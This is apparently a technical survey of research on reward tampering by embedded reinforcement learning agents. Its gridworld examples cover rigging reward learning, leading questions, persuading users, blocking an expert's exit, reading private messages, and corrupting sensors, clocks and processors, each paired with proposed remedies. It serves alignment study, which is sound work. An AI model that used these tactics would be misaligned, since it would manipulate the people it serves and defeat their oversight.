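Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. The father stands one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. An agent that asks nobody gives each career a probability of one half.

The standard agent takes its reward function from the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent uses the third remedy, so its reward function is the one the mother would name if it followed the safe policy of walking to her. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct and score both agents by it.

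| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | True reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
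| The parents agree | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the standard agent knows that the mother will say banker, it still makes the trip to ask her, because only her actual answer changes its reward function. The trip is a waste under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. When the agent knows that both parents will say doctor, it avoids asking them, because an answer would remove the 50% chance that money counts toward its reward. According to a theorem in the paper, every riggable process can lead an agent to sacrifice reward under all of its possible reward functions at once, given a suitable relabeling of those functions. An optimal agent with an unriggable process never does this.

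The counterfactual construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. An agent told to maximize the function somebody wrote there an hour ago cannot influence it. An agent told to maximize the function that will be there in an hour can write it itself. If the agent is told to maximize the function that would have been there if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing one.

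To make the learning process unriggable, the designers have to settle it in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. Settling the process in advance conflicts with the wish to keep it open to correction.

### An agent that is wrong about its sources

The child follows the same rule in all three cases, and only its beliefs differ. So whether a process is uninfluenceable depends on both the rule and the agent's prior beliefs, which may be false.

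Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", but the gridworld agent is sure they agree. It asks the father only because going to him saves two turns, hears "doctor" and collects the stethoscope. Its choice of whom to ask has determined its reward function, although it wasn't trying to influence the answer. If the parents had swapped places, it would have collected the money, so anyone who controls where they stand can steer what the agent learns to want. The agent never discovers its mistake because it has no reason to ask the second parent.

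Slight doubt that the parents agree restores the incentive to steer. Suppose the agent assigns a 3% probability to the mother saying banker and the father doctor, and divides the rest equally between the two cases in which they agree. Asking the mother then raises the expected reward by 0.03 × 9 = 0.27, more than the 0.2 lost to the longer walk. The agent goes to the mother because she is slightly more likely to say banker, the answer that lets it earn more reward. An almost uninfluenceable process can therefore still lead to steering if steering sacrifices little reward and some reward functions are much easier to satisfy than others.

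### A likelihood that leaves out tampering

In direct reward learning, the agent interprets feedback using a likelihood, which is the designer's model of how feedback relates to the intended reward. One proposal in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally, so that their actions reveal their goal. This assumption can work if nobody has manipulated the user, but it does not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted, which need not resemble rational behavior.

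In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, suppose the agent knows that the user wants the diamond and thinks there is a 50% chance that they also want the three rocks. The likelihood gives the user a 90% chance of answering truthfully, however the agent phrases the question. In fact, the user always answers "rocks" to a leading question.

After an honest question, the user says "rocks" half the time. When the user does, the agent values each rock at 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8 and expects 3.4 per step from bringing in everything. After the other answer, it brings in only the diamond, which is worth 1. The honest question is worth 2.2 on average to the agent and to the user. After a leading question, the agent always expects 3.4, but the user gets 4 half the time and -2 the other half, an average of 1.

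The agent's plan depends on how it predicts the answer. If it uses the designer's likelihood for this too, it expects 2.2 from either question and so expects to gain nothing by choosing the leading one. It may still ask the leading question because that question is shorter, which harms the user by accident. But if the agent predicts answers with a learned world model and interprets them with the designer's likelihood, it correctly predicts "rocks" and then incorrectly treats that answer as evidence, which gives it a reason to ask the leading question. The Bayesian guarantee requires one consistent set of probabilities, and a system built from separate parts can easily lack one.

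A likelihood that underrates the user's reliability can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as noise. The counterfactual form doesn't require specifying a likelihood by hand, provided that the agent can learn how feedback arises and that feedback arises the same way under the safe policy. However, the agent may still disregard an objection to something it would not have done under the safe policy. Suppose the agent scratches the floor while pushing rocks, and the user tells it to stop. Under the safe policy, it would have walked to the expert without scratching anything, so the user would never have objected.

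### Forcing the user to answer

Even with a correct likelihood, the agent has a reason to make feedback more informative, and Everitt and Hutter explicitly allow for this in their claims about reward learning (Claims 4 and 5 in the revised paper). They mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences. Such an agent does not corrupt what it learns, and it may even learn the intended reward faster and more accurately than one that asks politely.

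The incentive can be large. In the version with the expert and the fool, the expert's answer raises the expected reward from 0 to 2 per step. If the expert is about to leave for 30 steps, the agent loses 60 points of expected reward by waiting, so it gains by blocking the door. It could also avoid the wait by reading the expert's private messages.

An agent that is uncertain about the intended reward will allow for people's dislike of being locked in only if its hypotheses include that dislike. An agent whose possible rewards differ only in the value of rocks and diamonds gives no weight to the expert's freedom. Suppose the designer adds a hypothesis, with a probability of 10%, under which blocking the door loses 300 points. The expected loss is then 30 points, and the agent still blocks the door. At a probability of 25%, the expected loss is 75 points, and the agent lets the expert leave.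 The agent would also gain less from coercion if pressure made the expert's answers unreliable, but blocking a door need not make them less truthful.

### Users whose wishes the agent can change

The argument for uninfluenceable learning assumes the user's wishes are settled before the agent acts. But a recommendation system or a conversational assistant may change those wishes. The causal influence diagram then needs an arrow from the agent's action to the user's later wishes, which completes a path from the action to the reward.

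Suppose the user wants the diamond and no rocks, but a short talk with the agent could convince them that rocks are just as good. If the agent scores each step by what the user will want at that step, persuading them and bringing in the diamond and all the rocks earns 4 per step, the same as flipping the parameter tile did. The user's preferences now play the role of that tile. The agent can learn the new preferences with perfect accuracy, because it has no need to deceive itself about them.

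If the agent scores the future by the user's present wishes, persuasion scores -2, so the agent has no reason to attempt it. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If the user is about to learn that the diamond is stolen, a change-considering agent has a reason to hide this from them. A change-ignoring agent would not hide it, but it would plan as if the user would still want the diamond.

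Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a response to both persuasion and tampering with a reward function. They call a part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what would be good for it and an agent can easily do harm by influencing it deliberately. Examples include a person's political beliefs and the stored copy of a reward function. The agent should act in the rest of the world without using the delicate part as a means.

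To score an action a, the agent calculates the reward that would follow if a had its usual effects everywhere except on the delicate part, which instead develops as it would have under a default action. Designers can set this default by simulating a trusted policy, writing a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or holding it at its present value. Current-reward-function optimization holds the delicate part fixed, while counterfactual reward learning simulates a trusted policy. In the stolen diamond example, a trusted policy that leaves the user alone would let the news arrive, so the agent would plan for the user's new wishes and still gain nothing from persuasion.

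In the paper's demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path brings 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. A standard agent does so and collects 10. An agent that scores the short path as if the person were still standing there takes the long one. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it responds to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, even though it has no reason to cause them.

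Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them, and those who clicked returned more often. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence their loyalty. All three defaults slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

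The result shows that this method, like uninfluenceable learning, makes the agent safe only if the part of the world it has no incentive to change is also stable. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if actions not aimed at it seldom harm it. They think political preferences may be stable, since these already withstand many competing influences, but they consider proving stability an open problem. If the articles that most interest a user also happen to radicalize them, a recommender whose only objective is to predict clicks will radicalize the user, even though it gains nothing from the change itself.

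Estimating what would have happened to the delicate part is also difficult. Over more than one time step, experiments alone cannot identify the required effect, so designers need a simulation or additional assumptions. If the delicate part is a user's opinions, they need a model of how those opinions would have developed without the agent. Collecting data for such a model might require exposing people to the manipulation that the designers want to prevent.

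### The signal and what it stands for

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows what kind of fact its feedback is about. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that the agent can never learn this from data. A large reward is meant to indicate that something in the world has satisfied the agent's users. But the agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

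Cohen uses the example of a magic box to explain the problem in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast. The box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives the result. The data fits equally well with the hypothesis that the number on the box matters and the hypothesis that the number in front of the camera matters.

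The agent could test whether its goal depends on the number on the box or the number in front of the camera by holding a card with a 1 on it up to the camera while the box shows 0.5. If it treats the number it receives as the definitive measure of its goal, the result confirms that the number in front of the camera determines the goal. If it treats the number only as evidence, the card explains the result, and both hypotheses remain possible. Neither kind of agent gets an observation that favors the box.

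The argument that such an agent will interfere needs several premises:

1. The agent learns its goal from data while planning in an environment that it does not fully know.
2. It is capable enough to think of both hypotheses.
3. It does not start out nearly certain of the intended one.
4. Interfering with the signal costs it little compared with what it might gain.
5. It has some way of reaching the physical channel that carries the signal.

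The starting beliefs matter most for the combined agent. Suppose honest work would raise the number on the box to 0.8, while holding up the card would leave it at 0.5. If p is the probability that the camera's view is what matters, the card is worth p + 0.5(1 - p), which exceeds 0.8 once p passes 60%. A designer who could explain to the agent what "the box" refers to could keep p low. Armstrong and colleagues face the same difficulty with the parents, because an instruction to ask a parent requires defining both "asking" and "parent". World-state utility helps only if the designer can already identify the right part of the agent's world model.

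Inferring the goal from a person's behavior does not by itself solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues discuss a similar failure in approximate solutions to assistance games (also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). A person's recorded actions also reach the agent through some physical channel.

Critics object that a trained agent may not pursue reward. Training selects behavior that earned reward in the past, and the resulting agent may have no concept of reward. A defender can answer that an agent meets the argument's conditions, whatever its deeper motive, if it revises its idea of success according to the rewards it observes and then pursues success. The objection is stronger for systems that only learn habits than for the combined agent, whose designers explicitly give it hypotheses about its goal and have it plan with them.

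The argument's implications are also disputed. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen claims that six assumptions identified in the paper imply that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would cause everyone to die. One can accept that the agent would interfere with its signal but doubt that everyone would die, because that also depends on how much the agent could gain by protecting the signal and whether people could stop it. The weaker conclusion, that the agent would interfere, is enough to leave a route to reward tampering open.

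### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that could avoid the card without knowing which hypothesis is true. The agent selects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across these models.

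If the agent is 90% confident that the camera's view matters, ordinary planning favors holding up the card, which has an expected value of 0.95 against 0.8 for honest work. With β at 95%, the agent must also keep the hypothesis about the box. The card's worst case is then 0.5, against 0.8 for honest work, so the agent works honestly. With β at 85%, the agent drops the hypothesis about the box and holds up the card. Pessimism therefore protects the intended meaning only while the agent keeps it as a hypothesis.

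A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor decide when, under a guess drawn from the agent's beliefs, the mentor could do sufficiently better. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that for any event in a chosen class, designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Holding up a card could be such an event, even if no designer thought of it.

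These results assume that the agent's models include the true environment and that its models of the mentor include the mentor's actual policy. The general form of the agent is also computationally intractable. Finally, the guarantee applies only to events that have never happened. If a mentor once covers the camera to clean it, the guarantee no longer applies to covering the camera, only to a more narrowly defined event that is still unprecedented.

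### Corrupted rewards and cross-checks

An impossibility result from 2017 shows why agents need such assumptions. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues add a corruption function to the standard model of reinforcement learning. Like the self-delusion function, it turns the true reward in each state into the observed one. They call the extended model a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. In one of their examples, a robot short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower and observes the highest reward there. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment.

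If every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half of the greatest possible regret. For example, a robot that receives high reward in the shower has no data to determine whether the shower is truly valuable or its sensor is broken, and the same is true of baking cakes.

An agent that treats the reward as evidence can still be misled by corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues compare an ordinary agent with one that maximizes the expected true reward, which resembles the direct form of uninfluenceable learning. They assume that the number of corrupt states is limited, that the agent can stay in any state, and that good states are plentiful. Even under these assumptions, both agents' worst-case loss for some sets of possible environments is nearly the maximum reward per step in the long run. The agent that maximizes expected true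 reward settles on the observed value that seems the best sign of high true reward, and that value may come from a corrupt state.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a corrupt reward against. Richer feedback, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, can provide that check by letting the agent also learn about the state's reward from other states. For example, the shower robot could ask somebody in the kitchen how much they value a shower.

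Their smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Either report could be false, so three pairs of true rewards remain possible: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With decoupled feedback, the agent sees both rewards from both states. If it sees (0, 1) each time, then (0, 1) must be true, because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true rewards when it can observe every state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, correct reports always outnumber false ones.

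Careful laboratory evaluations and stories about human life can meet these conditions because they can describe situations the agent is not in, but learning from a person's actions often cannot meet them. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with two states in which the person prefers the first, but the agent misperceives every action the person takes in the second. The agent's observations there are equally consistent with the person preferring the second state, and the first state provides no evidence to the contrary. An agent that considers corruption unlikely therefore stays in the second state forever.

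Cross-checks rely on the limit q on the number of corrupt states, which an embedded agent may be able to exceed. If all the reports travel through one receiver and the agent alters it, every state becomes corrupt in the same way. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without further assumptions, the agent cannot distinguish consistent corruption everywhere from no corruption. Cross-checks therefore work best against faults that depend on where the agent is, such as a sensor that gets wet in certain places.

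Where such checks are unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest a quantilizing agent, which chooses at random among all states with a high observed reward instead of choosing the one with the highest. They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. The goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0.

| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
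|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, which favors better actions at random | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, with a threshold of 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilizing agent's true reward varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.32, because it sometimes chose the corrupt tile and stayed there. Quantilizing works when honest ways of earning a high reward greatly outnumber corrupt ones. An agent that can alter its own sensors may have far more corrupt ways than honest ones, since there could be a hundred ways to spoil a camera image and only one way to deliver the diamond.

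## Tampering with the hardware that runs the agent

An agent that can spoil its own camera image can probably reach other parts of its hardware. In the gridworld robot, one block of memory holds the reward parameters and another holds the world model. A processor reads both, scores the candidate plans and sends the chosen action to the motors, and a clock determines when the next step begins. The three remedies change what the processor computes, but the robot's arm can still reach the memory, the processor and the clock.

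### Changes that take effect after the decision

The earlier results also apply to the two blocks of memory. A change-ignoring agent is indifferent to later changes, and a change-considering agent tries to prevent them.

Everitt and Hutter's claims do not cover the processor, but we can add it to the diagram as a node with an arrow from the agent's first action and another to its second action. Since the second action affects later scores, a change-considering agent has a reason to protect the processor. It also has a reason to upgrade the processor, because it would pursue the same goal more effectively with a faster one. Everitt and Hutter mention that an agent could give itself more time to think per step by improving its hardware.

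Suppose the planner looks 10 moves ahead, but delivering a diamond usually takes 14. If the world model predicts that a faster processor would let the planner find the longer plans, the agent has a reason to install one. Installing it is not reward tampering, because the reward process stays accurate. The user benefits too, unless the agent takes the processor from a machine that somebody needs.

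An upgrade can still make the agent's choices worse if its world model has errors. In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, a planner that compared ten unfamiliar plans usually kept to a familiar plan worth 100 points, while one that compared a thousand almost always picked a plan worth 50. A processor a hundred times as fast would let the agent compare a thousand plans instead of ten. The agent would not foresee the loss, because it predicts the benefits of the upgrade with the same faulty model.

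A designer can avoid the incentive to upgrade by making the agent ignore changes to its processor. The agent then plans as if it would always choose actions as well as it does now, so it sees no value in making the processor faster or keeping it from breaking.

| Part | Reason of a change-ignoring agent to alter or protect it | Reason of a change-considering agent to alter or protect it |
|---|---|---|
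| Reward memory | None | Protect it |
| Model memory | None | Protect it |
| Processor | None | Protect it and make it faster |
| Clock | Alter it if this raises the total score | Alter it if this raises the total score |

The table assumes that the agent either ignores changes to all three of the other parts or considers changes to all three. Which of the two it does makes no difference for the clock, because the clock can affect the total score without affecting any later decision.

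### The length of a time step

Everitt and Hutter assume that the agent and its environment interact in discrete, objective time steps. They acknowledge that an agent able to manipulate these steps could get more reward by having more of them where reward is high and fewer where it is low.

Suppose a diamond is already in the goal area, so the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and the clock runs at 100 steps an hour. The agent can double the rate to 200, but whether this increases its total reward depends on its horizon, the period over which it adds up reward.

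| Horizon | Total at 100 steps an hour | Total at 200 steps an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 100 | 200 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 100 |

If the agent makes its hardware run twice as fast, it doubles its total over a horizon of one hour without moving anything, but it gains nothing over a horizon of 100 steps because it only reaches the end in half an hour. The combined agent's formula adds up scores until a fixed last step, so its horizon is measured in steps.

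Even if the number of steps is fixed, the agent can still gain by changing its clock speed, because it controls when the steps happen. Suppose it has 100 steps, earns 1 for each step the diamond is in the goal area, and needs half an hour to carry the diamond there. At 100 steps an hour, the trip uses 50 steps and leaves 50 that earn reward. If the agent slows the clock to 10 steps an hour during the trip, it uses only 5 steps and leaves 95. Discounting later steps also gives the agent a reason to slow the clock during the trip. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, a 50-step trip reduces the value of everything after it by about 39%, and a 5-step trip by about 5%.

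A designer could instead multiply each reward by the length of its step and fix the horizon in clock time. The agent then earns half a diamond-hour if the diamond is in place for half an hour, however many steps that half hour contains.

| What the agent adds up | Steady clock | Clock altered to suit the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step, over one hour | 50 | 500, at 1,000 steps an hour after delivery |
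| Reward per step, over 100 steps | 50 | 95, at 10 steps an hour during the trip |
| Reward times the length of the step, over one hour | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both changes are necessary. If the agent weights rewards by time but still has 100 steps, it can slow the clock after delivery. At 10 steps an hour, the last 50 steps take 5 hours and earn 5 diamond-hours.

The weighting also has to use the right measure of time. If the hour ends when the clock shows it has ended, the agent can stop the clock and keep earning reward. Stopping the clock gains it nothing if its world model predicts the real passage of time and its objective refers to that prediction, which amounts to world-state utility applied to time. Finally, the reward for a step has to be an average over the whole step. If the agent receives the reward for the state at the end of the step, it can make the entire trip in one half-hour step,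 arrive as the step ends, and earn half a diamond-hour for the journey.

None of the three remedies provides this protection by itself. When the agent alters the clock, its reward function is still correct, its beliefs about the diamond are still accurate, and nobody has given it false feedback. The causal influence diagram cannot represent the problem because it has a fixed set of nodes for each step, and an action that added steps would have to add nodes.

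### Changes during a decision

The argument about the reward memory depends on the agent reading its parameters, deciding and then acting, in that order. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the agent and the environment take turns, so nothing in the environment changes while the agent decides. A real processor needs time to decide, and the world changes in the meantime. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models an embedded agent this way, with an environment that is itself a computation simulating the agent. Each step of the agent's algorithm is a change in the environment's state, so a single decision spans many states, and the reward memory could change between any two of them.

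Suppose the gridworld planner scores three plans in a fixed order: bringing in the three rocks, bringing in nothing, and bringing in the diamond. Just before it scores the diamond plan, a fault swaps the two reward parameters.

| Parameters in use | Three rocks | Nothing | The diamond | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original ones throughout | -3 | 0 | 1 | The diamond |
| The swapped ones throughout | 3 | 0 | -1 | Three rocks |
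| Swapped before the last plan | -3 | 0 | -1 | Nothing |

The agent does nothing, although it would have brought something in under either setting alone. "The current reward function" has no clear meaning because the function changed while the agent was using it. The planner can avoid this problem by copying the parameters at the start and scoring every plan with the copy, as long as nothing alters the copy.

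In this example the agent has no reason to cause the fault, because a planner that scores a fixed list of plans makes no choices until it has finished. Many planners, however, choose which plans to examine next as they run. Suppose a learned component makes these choices, and its training rewards it for the score of the plan that the search returns. If some pattern of internal operations happened to disturb the rock parameter, the plan to bring in everything would score 4 instead of -2, and training would favor that pattern. Because the component acts before the planner has settled the score, its choices can affect the reward memory and, through it, the score that the component maximizes.

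The designer can apply current-reward-function optimization again, on a shorter timescale. A separate program keeps the parameters from before the search and uses them to score the plan that the search returns. The disturbed search now receives -2, so training no longer favors it. This works only if the separate program makes no choices that training could shape in the same way and the search cannot disturb the program's memory.

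### Physical effects of computation

Computation also affects the world without the agent choosing an action. For example, a processor gives off heat and draws power. The proofs exclude such effects by assuming that the reward function and the world model are private.

Suppose the user wants the robot to keep a greenhouse warm, and a long search by its planner raises the temperature by one degree. If the robot's world model includes this effect, the robot may gain by creating hard problems for itself, such as pushing the rocks into an arrangement that takes hours of planning to undo. The reward process would still be accurate, since the greenhouse really would be warmer, but the agent would be running its planner to produce heat.

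The same heat could corrupt the reward process if the thermometer sits next to the processor. A combined agent with an accurate world model would not gain from this, because its score depends on the temperature it believes the greenhouse has. If the heat instead damaged the reward memory, the agent's current reward parameters would still determine the score. The remedies therefore cover physical side effects that the agent's model predicts and that occur after the decision.

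The standard remedies do not cover selection by the designer. Suppose a company builds fifty slightly different robots, tests each in a greenhouse and keeps the one with the highest thermometer reading. It may pick the robot whose processor runs hottest next to the thermometer, even though none of the fifty planned to heat the thermometer. The planner's objective is the believed temperature, but the company selects by the observed temperature. A second thermometer at the other end of the greenhouse would remove most of this robot's advantage.

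### Whether the modeled agent is embedded enough

Readers have questioned how fully the agent in Everitt and Hutter's paper is embedded. One called it only partially embedded, because it models its reward function, but not the rest of itself, as part of the environment. Another objected that the model separates the actions that affect the agent's goal from other actions, when in reality they would be a messy subset of all the actions that affect the world. Everitt replied that the model is naturalized in the relevant way, meaning that it treats the agent as an ordinary part of the world. In the model, the agent chooses from a set of actions, the actions change the environment, and reward somehow results. He said that the division between the reward function and everything else is only a label to help the analyst, and that the remedy needs just query access to the reward function.

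Everitt is right that the agent needs no list of tampering actions. It scores every plan the same way, by the states that follow from it, even if the plan crosses a parameter tile. But the agent needs to be able to tell its reward function apart from the function's input. Everitt and Hutter's definition of query access for a changeable reward function includes telling the agent which part of the state holds the reward parameters.

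In the gridworld, if the planner runs the reward program on a complete simulated future, the program will look up its parameters on the simulated tiles. A plan to flip the rock parameter and bring in everything then scores 4, as it does for a standard agent. The plan scores -2 only if the planner uses the tiles' present values to score it. A designer who wrote the program can easily specify this, but it is harder when the program relies on settings and other programs spread across several machines.

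The objection that the agent is only partially embedded also describes the paper accurately, although the paper does model the agent's memory when it discusses belief tampering, and the 2021 version adds a world model that can change. Neither version includes the processor or the clock. Leaving out the processor does little to undermine the proofs where later changes are concerned, because the diagram can easily be extended. Leaving out the clock undermines them more, because the agent can gain from altering it in a way that no extra arrow captures.

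### Six routes and four simulations

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, call an agent dualistic if its actions can directly affect only the state of the environment, and partially embedded if its actions can also affect something else, such as its rewards, observations or beliefs. They list six parts that a partially embedded agent might corrupt. They also ran four simulations in which an agent was able to corrupt one of these parts.

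| Part the agent corrupts | Result of the corruption | Simulated | What removes the combined agent's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The agent always receives the maximum reward | Yes | Scoring plans with the current reward function |
| Reward function | Every state earns the maximum | Yes | Scoring plans with the current reward function |
| Observation signal | The agent always sees the most rewarding observation | Yes | World-state utility |
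| Observation function | Every state produces the most rewarding observation | Yes | World-state utility |
| Belief | The agent's memory holds the most rewarding belief | No | Scoring plans by present beliefs |
| Belief update | Every observation leads to the most rewarding belief | No | Scoring plans with the present world model |

The simulations used AIXIjs, a program that approximates Hutter's idealized agent AIXI by sampling possible futures. They ran on grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide. The agent knew the layout except for the location of a dispenser, which gave a high reward with a fixed probability. The agent lost a little reward for each move and more for bumping into a wall. One blue tile corrupted the reward signal, the reward function or the observations, depending on the simulation.

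Majha and colleagues found that agents went to the blue tile in all four versions. Those that planned far enough ahead did so consistently, but some with limited computing power missed it. In the version with the corrupted reward signal, the tile raised the reward to about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. With a gain that large, almost any detour is worthwhile once the planner has found the tile, so the simulation cannot show how an agent would weigh a small gain from tampering against honest work.

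None of the simulated agents used the three remedies, so the simulations confirm that reward-maximizing planners tamper when they can but do not test whether the combined agent would refrain. The list also omits the processor and the clock. Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule would have a reason to corrupt those beliefs. Everitt and Hutter answer that, for planning agents, this depends on whether the objective refers to present or future beliefs.

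Majha and colleagues also propose a general definition of vulnerability to wireheading, under which an embedded agent is vulnerable if access to its own parts leads it to behave differently from a dualistic agent. They concede that the definition may include desirable behavior, such as improving how the agent collects observations. By this standard, a robot that wipes dust off its lens is vulnerable, and so is a change-considering agent that walks around a parameter tile to protect its reward function. For hardware, whether a change makes the reward process less accurate matters more than whether the agent makes a change at all.

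### Theories that place the agent inside its environment

The arguments so far start with an agent outside its environment and then expose some of the agent's parts to it. Other theories place the whole agent inside the environment from the start. They clarify what an embedded agent is and what it can learn, but none provides a guarantee against tampering.

They mostly build on AIXI, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, while noting a significant gap between the theory and today's practice. AIXI gives an environment described by a program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as believing that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, so we can infer little about hardware tampering from its incentives.

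Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring moved the agent into its environment in stages. Their 2011 work on the delusion box included self-modifying agents in environments that could read and write the agent's program. In their paper on memory, they found environments in which an agent with an alterable memory can behave optimally only by acting truly at random. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) went furthest. Its environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits it in time and space.

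In this framework, the environment can produce a new agent at each step, including a new program and new hardware to run it on. The history is therefore a sequence of agents π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, with no separate actions or observations. Hibbard explains the parts of the definition, which gives a history of agents the value

V(π₁:ₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁:ₜ) [γₜ₊₁ u(π₁:ₜ₊₁) + V(π₁:ₜ₊₁)].

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces a particular next agent, u is the utility of the history up to that point, and γ is the weight given to that step. The sum runs over all possible next agents. The best design is the initial agent π₁ with the highest value among those up to a certain length. Orseau and Ring limit the length because the best initial agent might otherwise be infinitely long.

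Suppose one design earns 1 per step, but at every step the environment has a 10% chance of replacing it with a program that earns nothing from then on. Another design protects itself, which reduces its earnings to 0.8 per step but removes the risk. If all steps have equal weight, the unprotected design is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 over two steps, compared with 1.6 for the protected one. Over ten steps, the unprotected design is worth about 5.9 and the protected one 8. The framework thus automatically accounts for damage to the agent's program and hardware.

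The formula does not rule out tampering, because the value it gives a design depends on the utility function u. A design that will rewrite its reward memory and stop working has a low value if u measures diamonds in the goal area, but a high value if u measures the number in that memory. To apply the formula, a designer would also have to know ρ, which describes the universe we live in, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into" it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a framework with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

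An agent that reasons about its own future versions faces further difficulties. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat those versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive approach leads to faulty reasoning that lets the agent put off an important task forever. A robot with good reason to protect its hardware might therefore never repair a loose reward cable, because each day it trusts its later self to do it.

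Wyeth and Hutter study a smaller change to AIXI. Their "joint AIXI" uses the same set of programs to predict both its own actions and its observations. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the full series of correct rewards falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor keeps this probability above a positive constant.

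An adversary has to choose these actions, and no computer program could generate them, so joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to always add up to 1 also lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. It is an open problem whether this extends to environments with randomness. These results concern prediction, and an agent that predicts its rewards perfectly may still prefer to corrupt them.

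Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about reflective AIXI, which can consider environments that contain agents like itself. It does this using a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that may also consult the oracle. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a faster processor, so we cannot use the theory to predict whether a real agent would take one.

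*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) combines reflective oracles with agents that predict their own actions. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a "universe" made up of the agent and everything around it. If the true universe is among these hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even when the other agents in that universe are also learning. Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that meet this condition while considering every computable universe, and prove that such agents eventually settle into stable patterns of behavior in which each acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs.

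The results do not cover tampering with the agent's program or hardware, because Meulemans and colleagues exclude the possibility that the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy. Their agents also receive reward as part of what they perceive, as AIXI does, so predicting themselves better gives them no reason to leave the reward signal alone.

Self-prediction creates a new difficulty for the combined agent. Meulemans and colleagues' agents follow evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it indicates about the world as well as by what it causes. For example, if two copies of an agent are deciding whether to cooperate, each can take its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. Everitt and Hutter's agents follow causal decision theory, which counts only effects. Everitt and Hutter mention evidential versions as a possibility, but in their proofs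 they look for directed paths from actions to utilities, and evidence can connect an action to an outcome without such a path.

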